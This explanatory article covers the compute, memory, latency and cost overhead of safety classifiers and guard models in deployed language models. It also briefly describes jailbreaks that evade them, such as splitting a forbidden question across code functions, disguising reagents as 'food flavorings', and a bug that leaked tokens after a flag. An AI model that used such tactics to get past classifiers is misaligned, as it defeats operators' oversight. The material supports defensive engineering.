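# The compute and latency cost of input and output safety classifiers in deployed language models

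## What do input and output safety classifiers do, and where do they add cost?

A safety classifier is a program that reads the text entering or leaving a language model and estimates how likely it is to be harmful. When the estimate passes a threshold, the surrounding system blocks the request, cuts off the answer or sends the text to a second check. Companies that run chatbots and coding assistants use these classifiers to catch, for example, requests for help with chemical weapons or malware.

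The protected model is the language model that answers the user. An input classifier checks the user's prompt, an output classifier checks the answer, and an exchange classifier checks the answer together with the prompt. Many of these classifiers are themselves language models, called guard models, and run on graphics processing units (GPUs), as the protected model does. Checking therefore takes processor time, GPU memory and time the user spends waiting, just as answering does. How much of each a check takes depends on the classifier's size, how often it runs, and at what point in handling the request it runs.

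### Why developers add classifiers to models that already refuse

Developers train their models to decline harmful requests, which requires no second model, but people find jailbreaks, prompts that get round the training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of these defences at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had offered bounties to people who could break a guarded Claude model, and the researchers replayed a random tenth of those attackers' queries against versions with different protections. They counted an attack as successful if the answer was at least half as detailed as that of a model without safety training. About 16% of the queries succeeded against the model without safety training, and about 14% against the model with refusal training. An input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and input and output classifiers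 together reduced it to 0.5%.

The attackers had often changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers, which is probably why even the untrained model scored only 16%. A bigger reservation is that those classifiers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a public product. An improved version with a false-positive rate of about 1.74% did even better on the same queries, though nobody had attacked that version directly.

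Refusal training has since improved. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model resists jailbreaks significantly better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still kept its classifiers, and its account of preparing Astra describes layers of trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline abuse detection. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth, which is meant to limit the damage when any one safeguard fails. A classifier is also easier to change than the model it protects. Anthropic generates the training examples for its classifiers from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, so it can respond to a new threat by editing the list and retraining the classifier.

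Checking only the prompt or only the answer leaves gaps. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attackers who scattered a forbidden question through the functions of a harmless-looking computer program and asked the model to reassemble it, so an input classifier received only innocent fragments. Other attackers had the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which gave an output classifier without access to the prompt little evidence of harm. Anthropic's exchange classifier addresses both attacks. It first checks the prompt alone, then checks the growing answer together with the prompt, a batch of tokens at a time.

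### From prompt to answer

Suppose a user types a question into a chat assistant. The server splits the text into tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes. The model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, are already in GPU memory. If the system has an input check, it starts at this point and may finish later.

The protected model then works in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, reading all its parameters from memory for each token. *GAUSS* (Bharadwaj, Mallick and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report on predicting serving delays, describes prefill as compute-bound, or limited by the arithmetic units, and decode as memory-bound, or limited by the speed of memory. To avoid recomputing the earlier text at each step, the model stores intermediate results for every token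 so far in a key-value cache. This saves computation but uses more memory, a tradeoff that *Taming the Titans* (2025), a survey of serving methods, treats as basic to the field. The cache grows with the length of each conversation and the number of conversations in progress. According to *GAUSS*, this memory use, rather than computing power, usually limits how many requests can share a chip.

Each decode step must read all the parameters, so operators batch requests to make each read serve many users at once. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) estimates that at one token every 100 milliseconds, the GPU's arithmetic units are idle for over 90% of each decode step. Modern serving software lets a new request join the batch as soon as another finishes. It can also split a long prefill into chunks that run alongside other users' decode steps, which uses some of that idle capacity.

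Two measures describe the latency a user notices. Time to first token (TTFT) is the delay between sending the request and receiving the first token of the answer, and it consists mainly of queueing and prefill. Time per output token (TPOT) is the average gap between tokens after that. If an answer of N tokens takes T seconds and its first token arrives after t seconds, TPOT is (T − t)/(N − 1). For a guarded model, TTFT must include any time the first token is held before release. *ADTGuard* (2026), which presents a streaming safeguard, therefore includes the first risk evaluation and the resulting decision in TTFT.

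*Human-Less LLM Serving* gives typical latency targets for interactive services. The target for time to first token (TTFT) is 500 milliseconds to 2 seconds for chat and below 200 milliseconds for coding and voice, and the target for time per output token (TPOT) is 50 to 100 milliseconds. A 200-token chat answer that starts after 1 second and continues at 50 milliseconds per token finishes after about 11 seconds. A check that delays the first token by 100 milliseconds adds just that much to the total, but a check that adds 10 milliseconds to every token adds 2 seconds.

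Operators watch two further quantities. Throughput is the number of tokens or requests that given hardware serves per second. Tail latency is the delay at the slow end of the distribution: P99, for instance, is the delay that 99% of requests stay below. The tail can worsen long before throughput reaches its ceiling, because requests arrive irregularly and a few long ones hold up everybody behind them. Bharadwaj and colleagues model the queue for prefill with a standard formula for the mean wait,

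E[W] = λ·E[S²] / (2(1 − ρ)),

where λ is the rate of arrivals, S is the time for which a request occupies the server and ρ is the share of time the server is busy. Suppose that share is 80%, and that a check on the same hardware makes every request occupy the server 5% longer. The server is now busy 84% of the time, and the formula gives a mean wait about 38% longer. On a nearly idle server the same check would hardly lengthen the queue at all.

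### What the check itself consumes

Like any other language model, a guard model runs prefill and then decode. If its verdict is a single token, "allow" or "block", almost all of its work is prefill, according to *Persona Guardrail* (2026), and its compute and latency grow with the length of the text it reads. Much of that text is the same in every request. In that paper's workload, a shared preamble made up approximately 93% of the guard's input tokens, and a server can store the preamble's key-value cache and reuse it for every request. If a guard model writes out its reasoning before the verdict, decoding those extra tokens adds compute and latency.

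The guard's parameters also take up GPU memory for as long as the service runs, and its cache takes up more. If the guard and the protected model share a chip, the protected model has less memory for its own cache, so fewer users fit in its batch. If they run on separate chips, the operator pays for the extra hardware.

An activation probe avoids most of this overhead. It is a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations, the intermediate values the model already computes, so no second model has to process the text. The probe still has to fit into the serving software's schedule. *PGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, warns that a badly placed synchronisation point, where one part of the system must wait for another, can stall a whole batch and take far more time than the probe's own arithmetic.

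### Four places for a check

A safety check can run before generation, in parallel with it, on the answer as it streams out, or on the completed answer. When the check runs affects how much of each resource it uses. The table assumes a separate guard model.

| Position | Processor time | GPU memory | User waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before generation | One pass over the prompt; a block saves the protected model's entire run | Guard's parameters and a cache for the prompt | The whole check, added to TTFT |
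| In parallel with generation | One pass over the prompt, plus any protected-model work that a block wastes | The same, while the protected model fills its own cache | Only the time by which the check outlasts the start of the answer |
| On the streamed answer | Repeated work until the answer ends | Guard's parameters and a cache or running state for every open answer | A delay at each check, unless text goes out unchecked |
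| On the completed answer | One pass over the answer, after the protected model has done all its work | Guard's parameters and a cache for the full answer, held briefly | The entire generation plus the check, if the system withholds the answer |

The choice between the first two positions depends on how often the developer expects the check to block. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* recommends a blocking check when starting the main model would be too costly or too risky, and a parallel one when low delay matters more than some wasted work. OpenAI makes the parallel mode the default in its software kit for building agents, but warns that the model may already have consumed tokens or run tools by the time the check triggers. In a chatbot this wastes a little computation, but an agent may already have changed a file or cancelled an order.

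A prompt check can run in parallel with the model without letting unsafe output reach the user. Writer, which sells AI software to businesses, holds back the answer until the check finishes. The user notices no delay if this happens before the model produces its first token. Otherwise, streaming starts late and then proceeds normally.

Input classifiers don't check what the model writes, so the system must also check the output. If the answer streams, the operator must choose whether to hold text until it has been checked or show it sooner and risk exposing users to harmful content. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock offers both options, as AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* explains. In the default synchronous mode, Bedrock holds each chunk of text until its scan is complete. In asynchronous mode, it sends chunks immediately and scans them in the background, so the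 user may see inappropriate text before the scan catches it and blocks the rest.

A middle way is to check one sentence while the protected model writes the next. *SentGuard* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. Let an answer take T seconds to generate and contain M sentences, and let each check take D seconds:

- One check at the end gives a total of T + D.
- Stopping the model for a check after every sentence gives T + M·D.
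- Overlapping the checks with the writing gives T + (M − 1)·Δ + D, where Δ is the time by which a check outlasts the writing of a sentence, or zero if it does not.

If the classifier is faster than the language model, Δ is zero and the third total equals the first. The user gets the complete answer as soon as they would with a single final check, and can read the earlier sentences while waiting. However, the operator has to run M checks instead of one.

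Some guards work token by token. The one in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reads the prompt once, keeps a running state, and scores each token while the protected model produces the next, so it adds delay only if its step is slower than the model's. When such a guard does not hold text back, its speed determines how much text reaches the user before it decides. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) divides the guard's decision time by the protected model's time per token. If the ratio is below one, the decision arrives before the next token goes out; if it is between one and two, roughly one more token reaches the user. Implementation errors can let more through. During Anthropic's bounty programme, Sharma and colleagues found that one such error had let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the text, which had made one report look at first like a universal jailbreak.

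The simplest arrangement is to run the guard once, on the completed answer. But a system that relies on this check to block unsafe text cannot stream the answer, because the user would read the text before it was checked. In the 200-token example, the user would wait 11 seconds plus the time for the check before seeing any text, instead of 1 second.

### What a flag costs, and when a safeguard is fit to deploy

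A classifier's decision can cause further work. Several current Claude models have classifiers that can decline a request before any output or partway through an answer, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to treat partial output as incomplete and discard it. Developers can have the request retried automatically on another model. If the first model declines a streaming request before any output, the time until the first data arrives includes the failed attempt. If it declines midway, the customer pays for the input, the output already streamed, and the second model's work. To avoid repeating the failed attempt on every turn, the service stores for about an hour which model took over the conversation. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless cybersecurity work can set off its cyber classifier, and such false positives can add computation and delay as well as frustrate the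 user.

Sharma and colleagues include these concerns in their requirements for a practical safeguard. Its inference cost and delay must be reasonable, it must preserve time to first token and streaming, and it must raise few false positives. They attach no numbers to these requirements, but they later set limits on false positives when tuning their thresholds. False positives could rise over an unguarded system by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot dialogues, and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a test set for excessive refusal. They chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits and one similar limit.

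These requirements make it harder to catch attacks. Lowering any classifier's threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless users. When the same researchers trained classifiers of five sizes on equal amounts of data and held false positives to a fixed limit, the larger ones consistently caught more attacks. An operator who simply swaps in a smaller classifier to save money should expect to miss more of them.

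## How is the overhead calculated, and what does a percentage mean?

An operator choosing between a larger and a smaller classifier needs to estimate what each would cost before buying hardware. Operators usually start by counting arithmetic operations, which requires only the sizes of the two models and the number of tokens each one processes.

### Counting operations

For each token, a language model multiplies intermediate values by its parameters and adds up the results. Each parameter therefore accounts for about two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) sets out. Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only part of their parameters for any one token, and only these active parameters count. With N active parameters and T tokens, a forward pass (one run of the tokens through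 the model) takes about

2 · N · T operations.

The rule holds for the guard model and the protected model alike, so the factor of two cancels and the compute overhead is roughly

(guard's active parameters × tokens it processes) / (protected model's active parameters × tokens it processes).

Suppose a prompt has 1,500 tokens and the answer has 500. A protected model with 100 billion active parameters processes all 2,000 tokens, which takes 400 trillion operations. A guard with 8 billion parameters reads the prompt, then the whole exchange, for a total of 3,500 tokens. That takes 56 trillion operations, an overhead of 14%. If the protected model has 30 billion parameters instead, it performs only 120 trillion operations. The guard still performs 56 trillion, so the overhead rises to 47%.

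For a prompt of p tokens and an answer of a tokens, this arrangement costs

(guard's parameters / protected model's parameters) × (2p + a)/(p + a).

The last factor is close to 1 when the answer is much longer than the prompt and close to 2 when the prompt is much longer, so the 8B guard adds between 8% and 16% to the compute of the 100B model. In real traffic, the overhead tends towards the upper end of that range. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) cites averages of about 5,400 prompt tokens and 600 answer tokens in late 2025 from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. The formula gives 15% for those lengths. In a sample of 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges, Sharma and colleagues found averages of 19,323 and 607 tokens, which gives almost 16%.

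Caching can substantially lower or raise the overhead. If the guard keeps its key-value cache from the prompt check, and the second check begins with the same text, the second check has to process only the 500 new tokens. The guard then processes 2,000 tokens in total instead of 3,500, and the overhead relative to the 100B model falls to 8%. But the protected model can also use a cache. In a continuing conversation, it may already have 1,000 of the 1,500 prompt tokens cached, which leaves it 1,000 tokens to process, including the 500-token response. If the guard has no cache and still processes 3,500 tokens, the overhead rises to 28%.

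The simple count leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the earlier ones. That work grows with the length of the text. *LEAP-LLM* (2026), a paper on interpreting electrocardiograms with a language model, includes it in a fuller formula for prefill:

2NT + 4LdT² + 2dV,

where L is the number of layers, d is the model's width (how many values it carries per token), V is the size of its vocabulary, and N leaves out the vocabulary tables at the model's two ends. For a guard with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the dimensions of Llama 3 8B, the middle term adds about 6% to the operations in the example.

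Attention accounts for more of the compute as texts get longer. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification*, it takes as much compute as the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a typical model's parameters, when the text's length in tokens is about three times the model's width. For this guard, that is about 12,000 tokens. A wider protected model reaches that point only with longer texts, so the simple ratio understates the guard's share on very long prompts, unless the models use a newer form of attention that needs less compute.

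### From operations to money

*LEAP-LLM* also gives a formula for decode, with the same leading term of 2N operations per generated token. Generating a token therefore takes about as much arithmetic as reading one, but the prices differ. In spring 2026, DigitalOcean, a cloud company that resells access to models, listed Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at $1 and $5.

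Much of the difference comes from memory traffic, since decode rereads all the parameters for every token. The survey *Full Stack Optimization of Transformer Inference* (2023) compared BERT-Base, which reads a text in one pass, with GPT-2, which has the same architecture but writes token by token. For texts of equal length, the two models needed a similar number of operations, but GPT-2 moved far more data. In the example, if the protected model handles the prompt in one pass, it reads its parameters once for the 1,500 prompt tokens and about 500 times for the answer. A batch of 50 requests shares those reads, but each answer still accounts for about ten of them.

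A guard that returns a one-word verdict generates almost no output tokens, which are the expensive ones. If Haiku 4.5 served as the guard for Opus 4.6, reading 3,500 tokens would cost 0.35 cents, compared with 2 cents for the exchange itself, an overhead of 17.5%. If Opus tokens cost $5 per million whether read or written, the exchange would cost 1 cent and the same guard would add 35%. The higher price of output tokens therefore halves the percentage.

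The advantage shrinks if the guard writes out its reasoning. When Sharma and colleagues prompted classifiers to reason before deciding, the average output was about 233 tokens per prompt and 250 per answer. Adding those tokens raises the 8B guard's overhead from 14% to 16% when measured in operations, and the Haiku guard's from 17.5% to almost 30% when measured in price.

Open models give a wider range of examples. Morph's *Together AI Pricing* (2026) listed Llama Guard 4, Meta's 12-billion-parameter guard model, at $0.20 per million tokens in July 2026 on Together AI, which hosts open models. Maxim AI's *Llama-Guard-4-12B* gives the same rate for input and output. eesel AI's *A complete guide to Together AI pricing in 2026* gives the prices of three protected models on that host. A fourth pair of guard and protected model runs on Groq, which serves models on its own chips. Groq's *Day Zero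 Support for OpenAI Open Safety Model* priced OpenAI's guard gpt-oss-safeguard-20b at $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens, and the model catalogue Sim lists the larger gpt-oss-120b at $0.15 and $0.60.

The table applies these prices to the same 1,500-token prompt and 500-token answer. It counts only the 3,500 tokens the guard reads.

| Guard | Protected model | Check, in cents | Exchange, in cents | Overhead |
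|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.070 | 0.535 | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.350 | 2.000 | 17.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.070 | 0.208 | 34% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | gpt-oss-120b | 0.026 | 0.053 | 50% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3 235B | 0.070 | 0.060 | 117% |

In the last row, the check costs more than the exchange it checks. Qwen3 235B has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion per token, and its input price is the same as the 12B guard's. The operation count gives 95% for this pair and 30% for Llama 3.3 70B, so the two methods roughly agree here. The gpt-oss figure is a lower bound because that guard generates reasoning tokens before its verdict. Adding 483 of them, as in Anthropic's test, would raise the figure to 78%.

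List prices also reflect factors unrelated to the computation, such as competition and the host's margin. ModelCompare's *GPT OSS Safeguard 20B* lists that guard at $0.07 per million input tokens on Amazon Bedrock, while Maxim AI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* lists it at $0.50 on Fireworks AI, about seven times as much for the same computation. An operator with its own GPUs pays for them whether they are busy or idle, so a guard that fits into spare capacity may add almost nothing to the bill, while one that requires another machine adds that machine's full price.

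### Delay

Call the protected model's normal time to first token F and the duration of an input check D. If the check runs first and the model waits for it,

TTFT = D + F.

If both start together and the system holds the answer until the verdict arrives,

TTFT = max(D, F),

so the check adds max(0, D − F). With F at 1 second, a 300-millisecond check gives 1.3 seconds in series and 1 second in parallel. A check of 1.2 seconds gives 2.2 and 1.2. Several checks in series add their durations, and several in parallel cost as much time as the slowest of them.

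The formula for parallel checks applies to each request separately, so putting averages into it can mislead. A check that averages 300 milliseconds may still take 1.5 seconds for one request in a hundred, which raises the P99 TTFT but barely changes the average. If the model and the check are each late for 1% of requests, independently, about 2% of answers are late, because the system has to wait for both.

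The formula also assumes that the check does not change F. This is reasonable if the check runs on separate hardware, but running it on a shared GPU increases F, especially when the server is busy.

The percentage overhead of a check depends heavily on the response time used as the baseline. A check that adds 100 milliseconds lengthens a 1-second TTFT by 10%, but it lengthens a 200-millisecond TTFT, the limit that *Human-Less LLM Serving* gives for coding and voice, by 50%. A 500-token answer that starts after 1 second and continues at 50 milliseconds per token takes about 26 seconds, and the same check accounts for only 0.4% of that time.

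### Sending only suspicious cases to the expensive guard

In a cascade, a cheap classifier checks everything and an expensive one checks only what the cheap one flags. With C₁ and C₂ for the costs of the two stages and e for the escalation rate, the average cost is

C = C₁ + e · C₂.

Suppose the first stage uses 1% of the protected model's compute and the second stage, the 8B guard, uses 14%. The cascade then uses 1.7% if 5% of traffic reaches the second stage, and 8% if half does. It uses less compute than running the 8B guard on all traffic as long as C₁ is less than (1 − e) · C₂, which here holds until the escalation rate e reaches about 93%.

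The escalation rate depends on the traffic as much as on the classifier. *PGuard* reports a cascade in which an activation probe passed flagged responses to a reasoning guard. On Alpaca, a collection of mostly harmless instructions, the probe flagged 0.215% of responses. At that rate, a second stage that would add 14% overhead if it ran on every response would add 0.03 percentage points. A service under attack would escalate more responses, so its overhead would rise when it was busiest.

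The second stage also reduced false positives, cutting the share of Alpaca responses blocked from 0.215% to 0.056%. On a set of jailbreak prompts chosen as a stress test, the share of flags that were correct rose from 95.2% to 98.3%. The share of harmful items caught stayed at 95.2%, and it could not have risen because the second stage could not catch anything the probe had missed. A cheap first stage saves money on every request, but it also sets the upper limit on detection for the whole system.

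Average delay follows the same formula, D₁ + e · D₂, but most requests wait D₁ and the escalated ones wait D₁ + D₂. If each stage takes a fixed time, the P99 delay is D₁ at an escalation rate of 0.2% and D₁ + D₂ at 5%.

### Thirty steps instead of one

An agent works through a task by calling the protected model repeatedly, each time with the results of the previous action as input. If the system checks the input and output of every call, a 30-step run needs 60 checks, while a single question needs two. Serial checks of 100 milliseconds each would add 6 seconds to the run. Running the input checks while the model generates its response could remove up to 3 of those seconds. The delay from output checks is harder to avoid, because the system should not carry out an action until it has passed the check.

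Computation can grow much faster than the number of checks. Suppose the run begins with the 1,500-token prompt, and at each step the agent writes 500 tokens and receives 500 from its tools, until the transcript reaches 31,000 tokens. A protected model that keeps its cache processes each of those tokens once. An 8B guard that has no cache, and reads the full history before each step and the full exchange after it, processes 975,000 tokens. Relative to the 100B model's computation, that is an overhead of about 250%, before counting attention, which is no longer negligible at these lengths.

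With a cache that lasts the whole run, the same guard processes 31,000 tokens and the overhead is 8%. The operator has to keep that cache in memory for as long as the agent works, including while it waits for its tools. Showing the guard only the newest text would also cut the overhead to 8% without a cache, but an attacker could then spread a harmful request over several steps.

Each check still looks cheap in dollar terms. ModelCompare prices an agent step with 12,000 input tokens and 600 output tokens at $0.96 per thousand steps for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on Bedrock. At that price, checking every step of a 30-step run costs about 3 cents, which may or may not matter depending on what the run itself costs. A guard that output only a verdict would save about an eighth of that 3 cents.

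False positives also accumulate. If each check wrongly flags one harmless text in a thousand, and the errors are independent, a harmless run with 60 checks has a 5.8% chance of at least one interruption. At five errors per thousand, the chance is 26%. Errors probably cluster, because a topic that triggers a false positive at one step is likely to trigger another at the next, so fewer runs would be interrupted, but those runs would be interrupted repeatedly. A flagging threshold that is tolerable in a chatbot may still be too low for an agent.

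### No added delay, 140 GiB more memory

A check can leave the response time unchanged and still take up a whole GPU. *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example from encrypted inference. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on a prompt without being able to read it. This protects the user's privacy but also stops the operator from inspecting the prompt for attacks, so the researchers ran the safety checks on encrypted data too.

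The protected model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which ran on one NVIDIA H200 GPU while the guard ran on a second. Inputs were padded to 2,048 tokens and answers could have up to 200. The researchers defined the latency overhead as

Δτ = τ(model with guard) − τ(model alone),

measuring both times from the submission of the request to the release of the complete response. The overhead was zero for all three guards they tried. Writing 200 tokens under encryption takes so long that each verdict was ready before the answer was.

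| Guard | Added response time | Added GPU memory | Average attack success | Harmless prompts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 11.0% | – |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 0 | about 140 GiB | 7.1% | 1.83% |
| GradSafe | 0 | about 110 GiB | 10.8% | 0.17% |
| JBShield | 0 | about 5 GiB | 11.0% | 0.06% |

Llama Guard is a separate language model. JBShield reads the protected model's internal activations, and GradSafe uses that model's gradients, which measure how a change in each parameter would affect the output. JBShield needed little memory and rejected almost no harmless prompts, but it did not lower the attacks' average success rate. Llama Guard lowered the average by about a third but required a second GPU. It had almost no effect on ActorAttack, which pursues its goal over several turns and whose success rate fell only from 16.3% to 16.2%.

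Min and colleagues also found a way to run Llama Guard with no additional memory, by packing both models' data into the same encrypted blocks. This halves the batch that fits in those blocks, from 16 requests to 8. Tables of response times and memory use would not show this reduction.

Encryption makes the memory figures much larger than in ordinary inference, where the parameters of an 8B guard take about 16 GB at two bytes each. An unencrypted model also writes its answer far faster, which leaves less time to hide the check. The timing doesn't show how the check would affect streaming, because the system releases the answer only when it is complete. A block saves no computation here, since the server cannot read the verdict and has to generate the whole answer regardless. The same accounting applies to ordinary systems, where a second GPU can absorb a delay completely but the operator still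 has to pay for it.

### Before comparing two percentages

The overhead in the running example rose from 14% to 47% when only the protected model changed, so an overhead figure means little without the size of that model. For a mixture-of-experts model, the reader needs the number of active parameters to estimate the operations and the total number of parameters to estimate the memory.

An overhead percentage depends on its baseline, which can be operations, money, memory, throughput, time to first token (TTFT) or total response time. These measures can rank the same systems differently. In *PGuard*'s tests with 2,048-token inputs, one version of the probe increased TTFT more on a 9B model (3.56%) than on a 122B model (0.51%), but it reduced throughput more on the 122B model (2.21%) than on the 9B model (1.76%).

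Some differences in those tests are also too small to interpret. For one combination of model, probe and input length, adding the probe appeared to make generation 0.93% faster. A probe does not speed up the model, so this is presumably noise, and a gap of half a percentage point between two systems may be too.

An overhead calculation should include the token lengths of both the prompt and the answer, and specify which text each classifier processes. An output classifier that receives only the answer avoids processing the prompt a second time. A streaming check that starts from the beginning each time the answer grows processes far more than the 3,500 tokens in the example. The calculation should also account for caching, which determines how many of those tokens require computation.

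The overhead also depends on load and hardware. *PGuard* measured those small percentages with eight requests running at once. In a separate comparison on a fully loaded GPU, serving a second large guard model raised the cost to as much as 2.7 times that of the protected model alone. The same guard might not slow the protected model at all on a half-idle server or if it ran on its own chip. Measurements from a saturated GPU are a better guide to the cost of serving many users, while those from a lightly loaded GPU better indicate the delay a single user will notice.

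Finally, some published percentages are measured and others are calculated. Anthropic's 23.7% for its 2025 classifiers is calculated. Sharma and colleagues multiplied average token counts by the company's API prices, assuming that the classifiers' fixed instructions were already cached. They also treated each output as if the classifier read it once, in full, although the deployed design scores it token by token. Such an estimate is easy to reproduce and adapt to other prices, but it cannot include time lost to poor scheduling, which can be large. On a 35B model, one *PGuard* variant initially reduced throughput by 4.06%. Its developers cut the loss to 1.75% by changing how the risk scores were copied off the GPU, so that the server no longer waited for them. An operation count would have been the same before and after that change.

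## How much does a separate guard model add to each request?

A guard model that returns a short verdict on a short text usually takes 20 to 65 milliseconds on a recent data-centre GPU. An 8-billion-parameter guard that first writes a few hundred tokens of reasoning takes a second or more. Published timings for the same guard can differ by a factor of twenty, mostly because researchers measure different things but call them all "time per query".

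### One call to a guard model

In 2023, Meta's Llama Guard established the usual format for calling a guard model. The system fills in a template with the task, a list of hazard categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge the latest message, in that order. The guard processes the whole template in prefill, then generates either "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the codes of any violated categories. A system that needs only a score can stop after prefill and compare the probability of "unsafe" with a threshold.

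The first Llama Guard had 7 billion parameters and is now mainly of historical interest. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion and also accepts images. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up 24 GB, or 30% of the memory on an 80 GB H100, before it processes any text. Qwen3Guard-Gen, from Alibaba's Qwen team, comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. A related model, Qwen3Guard-Stream, checks answers while the main model is writing them. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0, which newer versions have replaced, took up 16.3 GB in one test, which corresponds to about 8 billion parameters.

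OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a mixture-of-experts model that generates reasoning before its verdict. Its download page, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, lists 21 billion parameters for the smaller version, with 3.6 billion active per token, and 117 billion for the larger, with 5.1 billion active. The larger version therefore does less than half as much arithmetic per token as Llama Guard 4, but needs far more memory. At two bytes each, its parameters would take 234 GB, so it fits on one H100 only because OpenAI stores them in compressed form.

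### Output length can matter more than model size

*REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared many of these guards on nine safety benchmarks. It scored detection by F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful items caught. A guard scores 100 only if it catches every harmful item and flags nothing harmless. The table shows some of the results, including the time per input when texts are processed in batches of eight.

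| Guard | Output tokens | Time per input | F1 on prompts | F1 on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 3.1 | 29 ms | 68.8 | 65.1 |
| Llama Guard 4-12B | 3.4 | 62 ms | 65.5 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 12.4 | 33 ms | 80.7 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 12.5 | 64 ms | 83.7 | 79.1 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B, verdict only | 1.3 | 34 ms | 80.2 | 79.1 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 285 | 792 ms | 81.0 | 81.0 |
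| REALGUARD-8B | 14.7 | 57 ms | 82.8 | 81.6 |

The smallest Qwen guard has one-thirteenth as many parameters as Llama Guard 3 but took slightly longer because it generated four times as many tokens. Removing a few words from a guard's output format may therefore save more time than halving its size. The Qwen guard also scored 12 to 13 points higher than Llama Guard 3.

The Llama Guards' low scores may not carry over to a particular service. Each guard learned its own definition of harm, and it loses points when that definition differs from the benchmark's. Qwen3Guard has a separate "controversial" label, which the table counts as safe. Counting it as unsafe would lower the 8B model's score on prompts from 83.7 to 76.5.

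### What written reasoning costs

*HARISSA* (2026), a paper on running small models locally, shows why output tokens take so long. On an NVIDIA A40 GPU, which is older and slower than the H100, a general-purpose 9B model handling one request at a time took 104 milliseconds to process a prompt (prefill) and about 30 milliseconds to generate each output token.

A 9B guard would need about 0.2 seconds to return a three-token label and 0.5 seconds for output as long as Qwen3Guard's. If it wrote a 260-token explanation before its verdict, it would take 8 seconds. Even the 2B model in the same test would need 2.1 seconds to generate 260 tokens, about ten times as long as the 9B model would need to return a label.

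The GPU spends most of that time reading the model's weights from memory. A 9B model occupies about 18 GB, which an A40 takes about 26 of those 30 milliseconds to read. A guard that reasons can therefore add little computation and still make the user wait several seconds.

### Whether the reasoning improves detection

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) argues that a written chain of reasoning is worthwhile when the task needs intermediate results, as a proof does. It considers a safety verdict closer to classification, because the evidence is already in the text. The paper's own guard, ResponseGuard, outputs a probability in a single pass without generating any text. The paper's estimate of the overhead of reasoning counts every reasoning token as another full pass, which overstates the computation for a guard that caches earlier results. The paper is right, though,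 that the guard has to generate those tokens one after another.

The argument seems less convincing for disguised requests, where the guard may have to work out what the user is really asking for. *GuardReasoner* (2025), which introduced the reasoning guard in the table, reported its biggest gains on adversarial prompts. Its 8B model reached an average F1 of 84.0 across classifying prompts, classifying answers and detecting refusals, compared with 78.9 for an 8B guard trained on one of the same datasets to give only labels.

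Some of that gap may come from the training data, because the reasoning guard was trained on several datasets. The paper includes a label-only guard trained on a mixture of datasets, but it averaged only 67.5, and its score for detecting refusals fell to 56.6. Adding data should not normally make a guard that much worse, so something probably went wrong in its training, which makes it a poor baseline.

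*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison by training guards with and without reasoning on each of three datasets and testing each guard on all three. With ordinary training, adding a simple chain of reasoning lowered the F1 on prompts in all nine combinations. One score fell from 83.9 to 83.6, and another from 81.3 to 52.6.

The paper's own method, ARBITER, did better. The guard writes one case for the prompt being safe and another for it being unsafe, then compares them. Training puts more weight on the parts of the output that decide the verdict. This beat the guard without reasoning in eight of the nine combinations, by 0.2 to 6.3 points, and lost by 3.2 points in the ninth. The paper did not test this training method on a guard that gives only a label, so some of the gain may come from the training rather than the reasoning.

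Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that adding written reasoning to a well-trained label-only guard would not help much. YuFeng-XGuard, which gives its verdict before its explanation, scored 0.8 points below GuardReasoner on prompts and 1.9 points below it on answers, but took less than a twentieth of the time. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, which gives no reasons, scored 2.7 points above GuardReasoner on prompts and 1.9 points below it on answers.

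A guard model that reasons is more attractive when the rules change often. Developers give gpt-oss-safeguard a written policy with each request, so they can revise the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports F1 scores for the 20b version of 82.9 on OpenAI's own moderation test set and 79.9 on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts. The 120b version needs more memory but did not score higher on either test, at 82.9 and 79.3. OpenAI warns that the models can be slow and costly to run, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still detect harmful content better.

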